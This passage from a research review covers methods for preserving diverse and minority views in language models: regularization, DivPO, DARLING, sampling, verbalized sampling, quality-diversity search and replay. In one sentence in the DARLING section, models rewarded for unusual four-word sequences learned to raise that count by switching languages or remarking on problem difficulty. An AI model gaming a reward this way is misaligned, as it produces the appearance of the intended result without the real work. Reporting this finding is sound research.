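Their explanation is that some disagreement is noise. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset, and much of this disagreement is probably random error rather than a difference in values. A high entropy weight reproduces both, and the formula has no term that distinguishes them.

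Entropy measures only differences between strings of tokens. The protection a minority view gets here depends on the share of raters who side with it, so a view that no rater holds gets none. One of the three diversity measures comes close to measuring viewpoints. GPT-4o-mini rated how much four answers to the same prompt disagreed logically, and this disagreement rose steadily with η. Slocum and colleagues also measured political representation and conclude that their models can express a wider range of societal viewpoints, but this doesn't show that any particular group's view would appear among the answers. As evidence of the damage done by ordinary training, Lanchantin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang and others in which models trained with the usual KL penalty expressed only a limited range of political views.

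### Equal chances for acceptable answers

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a quality threshold and leaves the rewards below it alone. Among the answers above it, MARA picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, called the anchor z, and gives every acceptable answer y the reward

r(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

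Rare answers get a bonus that exactly offsets their low probability in the reference model. At the optimum, π_ref(y) cancels out, and all acceptable answers are equally likely.

In a simple test, a model with three billion parameters earned a reward for writing either 1 or 2. All but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended up writing only one of the numbers, while many MARA runs wrote both about equally often. The results were less clear on open-ended creative requests. The number of functionally distinct answers rose from 4.0 before training to 4.6 with the better version of MARA, but each figure had a margin of error of about 0.25. Diversity of word sequences rose from 0.41 to 0.57, while embedding diversity fell from 0.22 to 0.19, which suggests that the answers became more varied in wording rather than in content.

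MARA equalizes texts rather than positions, which can leave minority views underrepresented. If there are a thousand acceptable ways to state A and ten to state D, A would get about a hundred times as many answers. D must also clear the threshold, so raters who consider it unacceptable can still remove it.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns to build an object step by step, so that the probability of producing each finished object x is proportional to its reward R(x). If the only two possible answers have rewards of 1 and 0.8, the trained network produces them 56% and 44% of the time. If both answers were equally likely before training, the optimum of ordinary KL-regularized training with β = 0.1 would produce them 88% and 12% of the time.

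Training minimizes the squared gap

(log Z + Σ log P(step | earlier steps) − log R(x))².

This form applies to objects that can be built in only one order. The network learns the number Z during training. When the gap is zero for every object, Z times the probability of x equals R(x), so the probability is proportional to R(x), as required. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for the same result within reinforcement learning by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which increases the reward for rare outcomes relative to common ones.

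*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson, 2026) uses a GFlowNet to plan synthetic conversations between experts and the people they help. The GFlowNet chose only the sequence of moves, such as a tutor's hint or a student's confusion, and a large language model turned that plan into sentences. The training data were 2,500 mathematics tutoring sessions and 1,040 emotional-support conversations. The reward depended on how well the features of the whole plan matched those of real conversations, and on how often each move followed the previous one in the data.

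Asthana and colleagues also trained a second planner with the same architecture and reward but ordinary reward maximization, which makes the effect of the training objective unusually easy to isolate. On tutoring, with GPT-5.6-Terra writing the sentences, the GFlowNet scored 0.57 on their coverage measure, the reward maximizer 0.17, and a language model that wrote whole conversations by itself 0.09. A fresh set of real conversations scored 0.96. The GFlowNet's data were also more useful for training a classifier to predict whether the student's confusion was resolved. On real sessions, the classifier scored 0.65 when trained on the GFlowNet's data, 0.29 when trained on the reward maximizer's, and 0.79 when trained on real data.

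However, proportional sampling is only as fair as the reward. A GFlowNet with R(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) would reproduce the sharpened optimum exactly. In the study, the researchers measured difference using features they had designed by hand, such as the length of a confused episode or the balance between hints and direct answers. Two tutors with opposite views on how children should learn mathematics would count as the same if their moves matched. Applying the method to opinions would require a list of positions and a reward for each, and a developer who already knew what share of the population held each position could sample from those shares directly.

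### Preferring rare good answers to common poor ones

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), the method of Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the ordinary DPO objective but changes which pairs the model learns from. For each prompt:

1. The model writes a pool of answers, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the score range form one group, and answers near the bottom form another. A setting ρ determines how much of the range each group includes.
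3. The rarest answer in the top group becomes the preferred answer y_c, and the most common answer in the bottom group becomes the rejected answer y_r.
4. Training minimizes −log σ(β log(π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)) − β log(π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r))), where σ is the logistic function. This makes y_c more likely and y_r less likely.

Ordinary DPO contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO seldom rejects a rare answer from the low-scoring group, so it penalizes minority views less, even when the reward model gives them low scores.

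In the test with invented people, DivPO raised the average share of unique values from 24% before training to 54%, with almost no change in quality scores. The original model had given the name Astrid to more than 10% of the people. In another task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and their quality score was 6.4% lower.

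Lanchantin and colleagues tried defining a rare answer as one with low probability under the model, one with uncommon words, or one that another language model judged to be rare. Low probability worked best on the story task but would be risky for opinions, since an oddly phrased statement of A can be less probable than a plain statement of D. A judge that compared positions would be better suited, but none of the experiments concerned opinions. DivPO also can't promote an answer that the model never wrote, and even a pool of 100 answers can miss D by chance.

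### Multiplying quality by difference

Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, puts difference directly into the reward. The model writes eight answers to a prompt. A classifier, trained on human judgments of whether two answers are equivalent, then sorts them into groups. Each answer receives

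quality × share of the other answers that are different,

with the second factor rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose five of the eight answers take view A, two take B and one takes C. If the classifier sorts by position, the difference factors are 3/7, 6/7 and 1. With quality scores of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.6 for C, the rewards before rescaling are 0.43, 0.77 and 0.6, so C earns a higher reward than A despite its much lower quality score. A view that none of the eight answers takes gets no reward, and a view that the model produces 2% of the time will be missing from a set of eight answers 85% of the time.

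Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts. They compared DARLING with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that here rewarded quality alone. For the smaller, eight-billion-parameter model, the number of distinct answers on a novelty benchmark fell from 5.28 to 2.08 with GRPO and to 4.34 with DivPO, but rose to 5.49 with DARLING. DARLING also had the highest quality scores. It won 55% of comparisons on a common chat benchmark, while GRPO won 49%. On competition mathematics, DARLING raised both the chance of a correct first answer and the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 tries.

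The results depended heavily on how the researchers defined difference. When they replaced the classifier with a count of unusual four-word sequences, quality held up but the number of distinct answers dropped to 3.59. In mathematics, models learned to raise this count by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

A learned classifier is harder to game, but its groups may not correspond to different views. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the question is where to shop for a leather wallet. The larger Llama model answered Amazon four times before training. After DARLING, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and then Bellroy again with different reasons, and Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct. That standard may suit a shopping question, but on a political question it would let a model earn the full bonus with four answers that support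 a higher tax for different reasons (schools, roads, the national debt and defense) and none that opposes it.

A bonus for semantic difference does not reliably preserve what a model already knew. Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) found in *ELITEREPLAY* that four training methods, including one with such a bonus, kept only 34% to 39% of a base model's correct strategies for writing database queries. DARLING's own tests covered chat, creative writing and mathematics, but did not measure opinions or values. Spectrum Tuning and Overton reinforcement learning, two methods from research on pluralistic alignment, instead start from answers people have given.

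## Sampling and prompting for varied outputs

Most people who use a language model cannot retrain it, but they can change how they sample its answers and what they ask it for. At best, these changes bring out views that training has left in the model with a low probability, since neither adds anything to the model itself.

### Temperature and truncation

Temperature controls how random each draw is. If the model gives option i the probability pᵢ, a temperature of T changes it to

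pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely options, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. The table shows the effect on the running example, treating each view as a single option.

| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.8% | 19.7% | 1.4% | 0.09% | 3,400 |
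| 1 | 60% | 30% | 8% | 2% | 149 |
| 1.5 | 50.1% | 31.6% | 13.1% | 5.2% | 57 |
| 2 | 44.4% | 31.4% | 16.2% | 8.1% | 36 |

In this simple case, temperature can undo sharpening exactly. If training has squared the shares, a temperature of 2 takes their square roots and restores the original 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. But no temperature can put D ahead of C, because raising two numbers to the same positive power doesn't change which is larger. Even an infinite temperature would only make the four views equally common, and a view with zero probability would stay at zero.

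Real answers consist of many tokens, and the software applies the formula to each token separately. This can change the ranking of whole views for a reason unrelated to how many people hold them, because a position that the model can phrase in many ways gains more from flattening than one it can phrase in only a few. Flattening also gives more probability at each step to tokens that make no sense in context, which ruined the doctor story in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues.

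Truncation rules limit this damage by removing unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling keeps every token that is at least a given fraction as likely as the most likely token. Either rule can delete a rare view. If each view were a single token, top-p at 0.95 would keep A, B and C, which together have 98%, and drop D. Min-p at 0.1 would also drop D, because it would keep only tokens with at least 6%, a tenth of A's share.

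*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether temperature brings out different values. It tested 21 models at temperatures from 0 to 1 and found that higher temperatures did not reliably widen the range of values in the answers.

### Asking for several answers at once

A model answering separate requests favors the same typical answer each time, because it has no access to its earlier answers. When it writes a list, it can use the earlier items to avoid repeating itself. Suppose squaring has cut D to 0.09% of answers. Three separate answers would include D about 0.26% of the time. If the model instead listed three different views, choosing each in proportion to the probabilities of the views not yet listed, D would appear 5.9% of the time, and a list of four would always include it. Real lists may be less varied,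 because a model can reword A and present it as a new item.

Verbalized sampling asks the model for a list of five responses, each with its probability. The prompt tells the model to sample at random either from the full distribution or from its tails, where every response should have a probability below 0.10. Zhang and colleagues, who also described typicality bias, reason that a model after preference training gives the most typical reply to any request. If asked for a joke about coffee, it gives a familiar one, but the typical reply to a request for five jokes with their probabilities is a spread of jokes, which may be closer to what the model learned in pretraining.

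For poems, stories and jokes, the researchers kept all five responses and repeated the request until they had 30. For simulated conversations they needed one reply per turn, so they either picked uniformly from the candidates or weighted the draw by the stated probabilities. This choice affects how often minority views appear. Suppose a model lists answers A, B, C and D with the correct probabilities, and D's is 2%. A uniform draw picks D 25% of the time, while a weighted draw picks it 2% of the time. The weighted draw represents D correctly on average, but it can still miss D by chance. If the goal is only to include D in the record, keeping the whole list is enough.

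In creative writing, verbalized sampling was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one text at a time, by a measure based on embeddings. People who compared pairs of texts on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) agreed about the direction:

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
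| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Another test measured the diversity of one 70-billion-parameter model's poems at successive stages of post-training. When the model wrote poems one at a time, diversity fell from 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers to 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed around 30%, about two-thirds of the base model's 45.4%. This is good evidence that post-training hides much of a model's variety without destroying it. Verbalized sampling also gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than the alternatives at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, so users can combine it with temperature adjustments.

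Other experiments came closer to measuring coverage and prevalence. Models asked to name a US state, one answer at a time, kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appears in a large pretraining dataset (KL divergence of 0.12). On 40 questions of this kind, verbalized sampling produced more of the correct answers, with almost no wrong ones. In simulated conversations about giving to a children's charity, it brought the distribution of donations closer to what people had given.

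The gains carried over to synthetic data. The researchers had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions each, then trained three small models on the results. The small models averaged 36.1% accuracy on three mathematics tests when trained on questions from verbalized sampling, 34.3% with questions from plain lists, and 30.6% with questions written one at a time. The last figure was below the 32.8% they scored without this training.

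None of these experiments measured opinions, and several of the gains over a plain list were small. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about choosing a model for each request. Its main experiments left out verbalized sampling because that method did no better than asking the model to list every answer it could. Its measure, diversity coverage, is the total quality score of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total. The table shows the results for 92 open-ended questions, with 100 answers per question.

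| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all possible answers | 16.2% | 16.5% |
| The same, with probabilities | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| System prompt asking for all responses | 14.9% | 11.1% |
| The same, with probabilities | 15.3% | 11.1% |

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking for a set of answers, and the probabilities seem to add little. The two papers do not directly contradict each other, because Zhang and colleagues compared lists of a fixed length, whereas this comparison asked for as many answers as possible. It also covered only two models, neither recent.

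However, longer lists contain worse answers on average. On a larger set of real user requests, diversity coverage across 18 models averaged 9.9% when they were asked for one answer, 13.2% for two and 18.1% for all. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 4.5 and then 3.7 on a ten-point scale, and answers further down a list tended to be worse. This is a particular problem for minority views. A model will probably list A before D, so D may get the shortest and weakest statement, and coverage would improve while fidelity fell. A possible remedy, which Liu and colleagues did not test, is to use the list only to find positions, then request a full statement of each one separately.

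A stronger model may not help either. Five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 18.8% and 21.5% when asked for all answers. An open model with only one billion parameters scored 23.8% because it wrote many more distinct answers, though of lower quality.

### Giving the generator a memory

A list prevents repetition only within one request, and a developer who needs thousands of examples has to make hundreds of requests. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5-mini for five exam questions 200 times, without giving it any record of earlier batches. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. Users could not raise the temperature because the model's interface did not offer that setting.

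Dynamic Context Evolution gives the generator a memory through a loop:

1. The model proposes five ideas and estimates how likely another model would be to produce each of them. The system discards any idea with an estimate of 0.10 or more.
2. The system compares the embeddings of the remaining ideas with those already in its memory. It rejects an idea if its similarity to any stored idea exceeds 0.85, and stores the others.
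3. The system writes the next prompt. It names ten recent ideas and five from crowded areas as things to avoid, and shows how many ideas each category has.
4. The prompt also includes one of four instructions, which rotate: fill a neglected category, reverse an assumption behind recent ideas, borrow from another industry, or work under an extreme constraint.

The loop eliminated near-duplicates between early and late batches in all three domains tested (exam questions, packaging ideas and writing prompts). This is unsurprising, since the memory rejects ideas using the same similarity threshold that defines a near-duplicate. Rejecting duplicates alone also brought the near-duplicate rate to zero.

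The changing prompt probably matters more than duplicate removal. On packaging, the full system produced 17 or 18 clusters of ideas in each of three runs, while independent requests produced 2, 14 and 17. Duplicate removal alone gave 9 clusters in its single run, and the changing prompt alone gave 17. The full system's advantage over independent requests disappeared when the researchers allowed smaller clusters, so that finding is only tentative.

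The model's own estimates of obviousness were unreliable, with a correlation of only −0.065 with an idea's distance from the center of all the ideas. The 0.10 cutoff would have removed 852 of 1,000 ideas from independent requests, and 97% of those 852 duplicated nothing already in the set. Filtering can also leave too little data to be useful. Lingo and Chhajer's classifier trained on exam questions from their system scored 12.7%, while the one trained on unfiltered questions scored 83.8%, but the first had only 54 training examples and the second had 355.

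The system would need changes before it could safely collect opinions. With accurate estimates, the 0.10 cutoff would remove A and B and leave only C and D. The memory could do more harm. If the embedding model confuses opposite stances, the system might reject a new view as a duplicate of its opposite, and the rejected view is more likely to be the less common one because common views tend to arrive first. Storing positions and checking whether two statements take the same side would avoid this. Telling the generator which categories it has neglected would then be valuable, provided the categories are stable. In the packaging test, the model invented 707 category labels for 950 ideas, so nearly every category looked neglected.

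### The Community Alignment study

The study by Zhang, Milli and colleagues is more relevant to minority views than the experiments above, because it measured the values behind answers and compared them with what people wanted. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast or advice on talking to one's mother. Each person saw 20 of them and chose the best of four responses to each.

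In most sets, the responses varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and accept social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and tolerance. Each of these sets contained one response from each end of its dimension, a balanced response and a default answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

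The researchers scored a choice as 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced, and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented, then averaged each person's scores. In every country, people were spread across all four combinations of values. Differences between countries were small, perhaps because the requests were not political.

The 21 models answered the same prompts in their own words, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaned to either side of the balanced response. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models leaned on average toward secular-rational and self-expression values. The models matched only 41% of human preferences. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

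The 41% is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions, which is a generous definition of a match. But the human scores leave out every case where someone chose the default Llama answer, which Americans did 61% of the time. The figure therefore shows that when people chose among responses written to express different values, many chose values that the models seldom expressed unprompted, not that 59% of people disliked what the models wrote.

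Developers who collect preference data usually show people up to four answers, so the researchers also examined sets of four. Four independent answers at a given temperature included at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time. The researchers then tried negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely, by asking the model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values", without naming any. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. Reaching 60% coverage of traditional values with independent answers would have taken at least 23 answers per prompt.

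The researchers then used these sets as training data. They compared three kinds of set, all answering prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations about values: four independent answers from one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four answers written together by one model. GPT-4o chose the answer in each set that best fitted a target value. The researchers then tried four ways of adapting two Llama models to that value: putting ten examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on the chosen answers, fine-tuning followed by DPO, and fine-tuning followed by GRPO. The table shows how often the adapted 70-billion-parameter model beat the original on the target value, so 50% means no change.

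| Target value and method | Independent, one model | Independent, 21 models | Written together, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, examples in prompt | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Traditional, fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Traditional, DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Traditional, GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |
| Survival, examples in prompt | 43.3% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| Survival, fine-tuning | 52.2% | 60.0% | 78.4% |
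| Survival, DPO | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Survival, GRPO | 57.3% | 60.0% | 88.4% |

When all four answers express the same values, a choice between them shows almost nothing about which values the chooser prefers. Models learned the target values better from four answers that one model wrote together than from answers that 21 models wrote separately. The gains were large for the three methods that changed the model's parameters and small for examples in the prompt. There was no gain in one case, where the eight-billion-parameter model was given examples in the prompt to teach it survival values. It won 42.8% of comparisons when the examples came from answers written together and 49.4% when they came from the 21 models.

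The researchers then used the same kind of prompt to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and people explained their choice in 44% of them. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset can show disagreement about a single request. But a group of ten will often miss a rare view. The chance that at least one of them holds C is 57%, and for D it is 18%. The four methods in the table did not train on this dataset, so their win rates do not show how well training on it works. The dataset also underrepresents some groups, partly because all the participants needed some English.

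### What a prompt cannot recover

A model can list only the views it can generate. Zhang, Milli and colleagues argue that models know about a wide range of values but express only some by default. The new prompt raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, which supports this claim for outlooks as widespread as traditional values, though 40% of sets still had none. The increase is much weaker evidence that models can generate a position that 2% of people hold and few write about.

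The probabilities a model states may not match the share of people who hold each view. The best result for verbalized sampling was a match with how often US states appear in text, but people who hold a view may write about it far more or far less than others do. If 2% of people hold D but 20% of articles defend it, a model that reproduced its training data perfectly would still overstate D tenfold. Where a survey exists, it is safer to take the positions from the model's list and the weights from the survey.

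The coverage figures measure variety on only two dimensions. These were not chosen arbitrarily, since the choice followed a smaller study in which about 200 people per country could describe responses they would have preferred. Still, a set of answers could span both dimensions and omit every view that differs on something else, such as the moral standing of animals. The paper describes its evidence that the prompt helps as weaker than its evidence that independent sampling fails, because the improvement was tested on only these two dimensions. The fidelity of the answers is also untested, since GPT-4o decided which ones counted as traditional and nobody asked people with traditional values whether the new answers represented their views.

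## Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search looks for the best answer of each kind instead of the best answers overall. Choosing among a model's answers by quality alone can lose D even when some of them state it. If software keeps the ten highest-scoring of 100 answers and only two of the 100 state D, D is kept only if one of those two outscores almost every statement of A and B.

### How MAP-Elites works

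Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user first chooses descriptor axes, which are the ways in which solutions should differ. For a walking robot, these might be height and mass. Dividing each axis into ranges produces a grid of cells, known as the archive. Each cell holds at most one solution, its elite. After placing some starting solutions in the grid, the algorithm repeats four steps:

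1. Choose a solution from the archive at random as the parent.
2. Mutate the parent, which means changing it to make a new solution.
3. Score the new solution's quality and work out which cell it belongs to.
4. Put it in that cell if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current elite. Otherwise, discard it.

The running example needs only one axis with four cells, one for each view. Suppose seven answers arrive in this order, with quality scores from 0 to 1:

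| New answer | Score | Effect on the archive | Best answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | Fills cell A | A (0.80) |
| B | 0.75 | Fills cell B | A (0.80) |
| A | 0.90 | Replaces the elite in cell A | A (0.90) |
| D | 0.40 | Fills cell D | A (0.90) |
| C | 0.60 | Fills cell C | A (0.90) |
| A | 0.85 | None | A (0.90) |
| D | 0.55 | Replaces the elite in cell D | A (0.90) |

Best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, would keep only one statement of A. Keeping the best four would give three statements of A and one of B. The archive keeps all four views, although every statement of A scored higher than both statements of D. Researchers usually measure success by the QD score, the sum of the elites' scores, which is 2.80 here. Losing D would lower it by 0.55, while a perfect statement of A would raise it by only 0.10.

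D also benefits from how the algorithm chooses parents. Once all four cells are full, D is the parent in a quarter of the iterations, so the search tries to improve D as often as A. But D gets this protection only after it first appears, which may take many attempts. Some later versions therefore pick an empty or weak cell and ask the model to write something for it.

### Language models as writers and judges

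Early quality-diversity methods needed axes that a program could measure, such as a robot's mass. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF; Bradley, Dai et al., 2023) extended MAP-Elites to creative writing by using language models to mutate, score and sort texts. For mutation, a model reads a few texts from the archive and writes a similar one. A second model judges whether the new text is a good piece on the topic, and the probabilities of its answering "yes" and "no" give the quality score. A similar question determines which cell of the archive the text belongs in.

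One experiment produced opinions about eating vegetables and plant-based food. The only axis was sentiment, which the researchers divided into 20 cells from negative to positive. They started with three handwritten opinions (one positive, one neutral and one negative) and compared QDAIF with four simpler methods:

- a fixed prompt containing the three opinions
- the same prompt with the opinions in random order
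- a prompt with examples drawn from a growing pool of all earlier outputs
- a prompt with examples drawn from the 100 highest-quality outputs

Each method ran for 2,000 iterations, with five repetitions. QDAIF had a significantly higher QD score than every alternative, for both opinions and short stories. Selecting for quality alone did not significantly beat the fixed prompt.

QDAIF's advantage was much smaller in human ratings. The raters, who were co-authors and colleagues, did not know which method had written each text. Averaged over the opinion test and two story tests, the QD score based on their ratings was 0.772 for QDAIF and 0.767 for the fixed prompt. The raters scored the fixed prompt's texts slightly higher on average (4.13 against 3.90 on a five-point scale). However, they saw only five texts per run and sorted them into three categories, so their ratings could hardly show an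 advantage spread over 20 cells.

The judging model agreed with a human rater about the category 73% of the time, as often as two raters agreed with each other. When both raters agreed, the model matched them 82% of the time. Its quality scores stopped tracking human ratings at the top of the scale, between 0.995 and 1, probably because the search had found phrasings that the model overrated.

The main reason for caution about minority views is that the axis measures sentiment rather than position. Someone who avoids meat for the sake of animals and someone who avoids it to lose weight can be equally positive about vegetables. Their opinions would then share a cell, and the search would keep only the higher-scoring one.

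### Evolving a generator of personas

In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), a team at Google DeepMind, used evolutionary search to evolve a program that writes personas, which are descriptions of people for a language model to play. The finished program can produce a varied group for a new subject without another search. In the program, a language model first writes short descriptions one after another, deciding where each person stands on the chosen axes. It then expands all the descriptions into full personas in parallel.

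To test candidate programs, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write most of the material for 50 questionnaires, on subjects from American conspiracy theories in 2024 to Viking warriors. Most had two or three axes. The researchers used 40 questionnaires for training and validation and ten for the final test. For each questionnaire, a program wrote 25 personas, and a model played each one and answered on five-point scales. The software cleared its memory after every question. A persona's position was its average answer on each axis.

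AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by having language models rewrite them, searched for code that would spread these positions more widely. It ran ten separate populations of programs for 500 iterations. Each population kept its best program on each of six metrics: coverage, the volume the personas enclose, the smallest and average distances between them, the size of the largest empty region, and the difference from an even spread. To measure coverage, the software draws 10,000 random points and counts how many lie within a fixed distance of a persona. It sets that distance so that evenly spread personas would cover at least 99% of the points.

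The elites here are programs rather than opinions, so no cell is reserved for a particular view. A rare position survives only because a program scores lower when it leaves a region empty.

The table compares the best program with four baselines. Nemotron Personas is a dataset of 100,000 personas based on US demographic statistics. In the diversity-prompting baseline, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the original program to make it as diverse as possible. The Concordia generator invents formative memories for each person. The last baseline gives the model only a name. The final column compares 100 personas from each source with 1,000 people's answers to the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire.

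| Source of personas | Coverage, 40 training and validation questionnaires | Coverage, 10 test questionnaires | Test coverage with 100 personas | Coverage of human traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 62.9% |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 51.5% |
| Diversity prompting | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 54.1% |
| Concordia generator | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 44.0% |
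| Name only | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 28.1% |

(Scores are lower with 100 personas because the fixed distance shrinks as the group grows.)

The evolved generator had the highest coverage in every column. Its lead over diversity prompting was 0.17 on the ten test questionnaires but only 0.04 on the other 40, so a good prompt may achieve more of the benefit than the test result suggests.

The comparison with Nemotron is also somewhat uneven, because the generator receives the axes in advance and can write a position on them into the persona, while Nemotron's personas were not written for these axes. One evolved persona, a former electrician, gives his own "AGI Threat Appraisal" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) as 0.91, using the exact name of a questionnaire axis. Coverage of this kind shows that a model can play a position when told to, which is useful, but it does not show that the program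 discovered a position nobody had specified.

The human comparison is stronger evidence, since the search did not use the people's answers. Of the evolved personas, 98% fell within the range of human answers, so few were unrealistic despite the wider spread. However, the personas missed more than a third of the human range. The comparison also covers only personality traits, and gives little evidence about whether personas accurately represent real groups.

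### Covering a range and matching its shares

Paglieri and colleagues distinguish support coverage, which means including every position people might take, from density matching, which means representing each position in proportion to how many people hold it. They aim for support coverage because rare users often cause the failures that matter when developers test a product.

The generator came closest to the human distribution of personality traits, with a KL divergence of 0.99, compared with 2.16 for diversity prompting and 3.00 for Nemotron. This is probably because the other personas clustered so tightly around agreeable answers that spreading them out brought them closer to real people. Spreading answers out will not have this effect for every question, since an archive with one elite per view gives a rare view such as D far more than its real share.

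Paglieri and colleagues suggest resampling a broad set of personas to match any desired distribution. If you know the true shares, weighting the personas is safer, because a small resample can lose D again by chance.

### Archives of training problems

*SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a more diverse archive produces better training data. The researchers generated mathematics problems and sorted them by the combination of skills needed to solve them, such as algebra and polynomial factoring. They excluded problems that a smaller model solved in fewer than 10% or more than 90% of 16 attempts. Within each combination, the search then favored problems that the model seldom solved.

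The quality-diversity version produced usable problems with about 3,000 combinations of skills, compared with about 2,000 from rewriting random problems in the original dataset. But the model trained on the more diverse data scored lower on the main test, at 44% compared with 47% for the simpler method. Without synthetic data, the score was 38%.

One explanation is that the simpler method produced more usable problems from the same number of attempts. Another is that hard problems were more likely to have wrong answers. A flawed problem could score highly, become a parent, and lead to more flawed problems. Selecting for difficulty and diversity after generation worked better. Havrilla and colleagues did this with a pool of about 150,000 problems made by the simpler method, and their selection beat a random one of the same size by up to three percentage points.

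The same thing could happen with opinions. If a judging model scores a vivid caricature of D higher than a fair statement of it, the caricature will take D's cell and shape later versions. Fidelity would then fall with each generation, even though coverage would still be perfect.

An archive can also fill up with items that differ only superficially. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) evolved mathematics problems while a model trained on them, using an archive with cells for settings such as environmental or scientific. One mutation turned a question about fog covering a city into one about fog in a scientific experiment, without changing the calculation or the answer. Training on problems with new settings raised accuracy on close variants of the original problems from 88.0% to 94.1%. On MATH-500, a test with less familiar problems, accuracy was 68.0% before training and 67.4%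 after. With other mutations that changed the mathematics, it was 69.6%, but all three figures are within each other's margins of error. An opinion archive with cells for the speaker's job or writing style could likewise look full but contain only opinion A.

### Replaying rare answers during training

The best evidence on persistence comes from EliteReplay, a reinforcement learning method that Moussa and colleagues tested on writing database queries. It first builds a separate archive for each of 1,000 training questions. A labeling model lists possible approaches, including some that the first samples lack, and the search prompts the base model to try those missing from the archive. Each cell in the archive holds one query that software has checked, and only a shorter correct query can replace it.

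Reinforcement learning then minimizes

(1 − μ)L_GRPO + μL_replay.

L_GRPO is the ordinary training loss. L_replay is the average per-token negative log-likelihood of archived queries, so it rises when the model becomes less likely to write them. The weight μ was only 0.05.

EliteReplay kept 62% of the base model's correct strategies on one set of databases and 60% on another set not used in training, while the four other methods in the study kept at most 39%. On the first set, 128 samples contained an average of 9.1 distinct correct strategies with EliteReplay and 6.2 with the best competing method. Replaying ordinary correct samples instead of the archive gave 7.4. Training on the archive only before reinforcement learning gave 3.0, the same as with no archive, because the later training removed the rare answers.

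The results on ambiguous questions are more relevant to differing views. For instance, a request for the employees of a department could mean its current staff or everyone who has ever worked there. With 128 samples, EliteReplay covered both meanings for 27.0% of such questions, compared with 14.2% for the best competing method. The model before training covered both for 37.0%, so EliteReplay recovered only part of the coverage lost in training.

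Moussa and colleagues tested one four-billion-parameter model on tasks where software can verify the answer. Software can't verify a statement of opinion D in this way, so D's supporters would have to approve the archived version. The replay loss also balances its samples across a question's filled cells. With opinions, this balancing would push D toward the same share as the others, so a developer who wanted to keep D at 2% would have to weight the cells differently.

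### Views with no cell, or the wrong one

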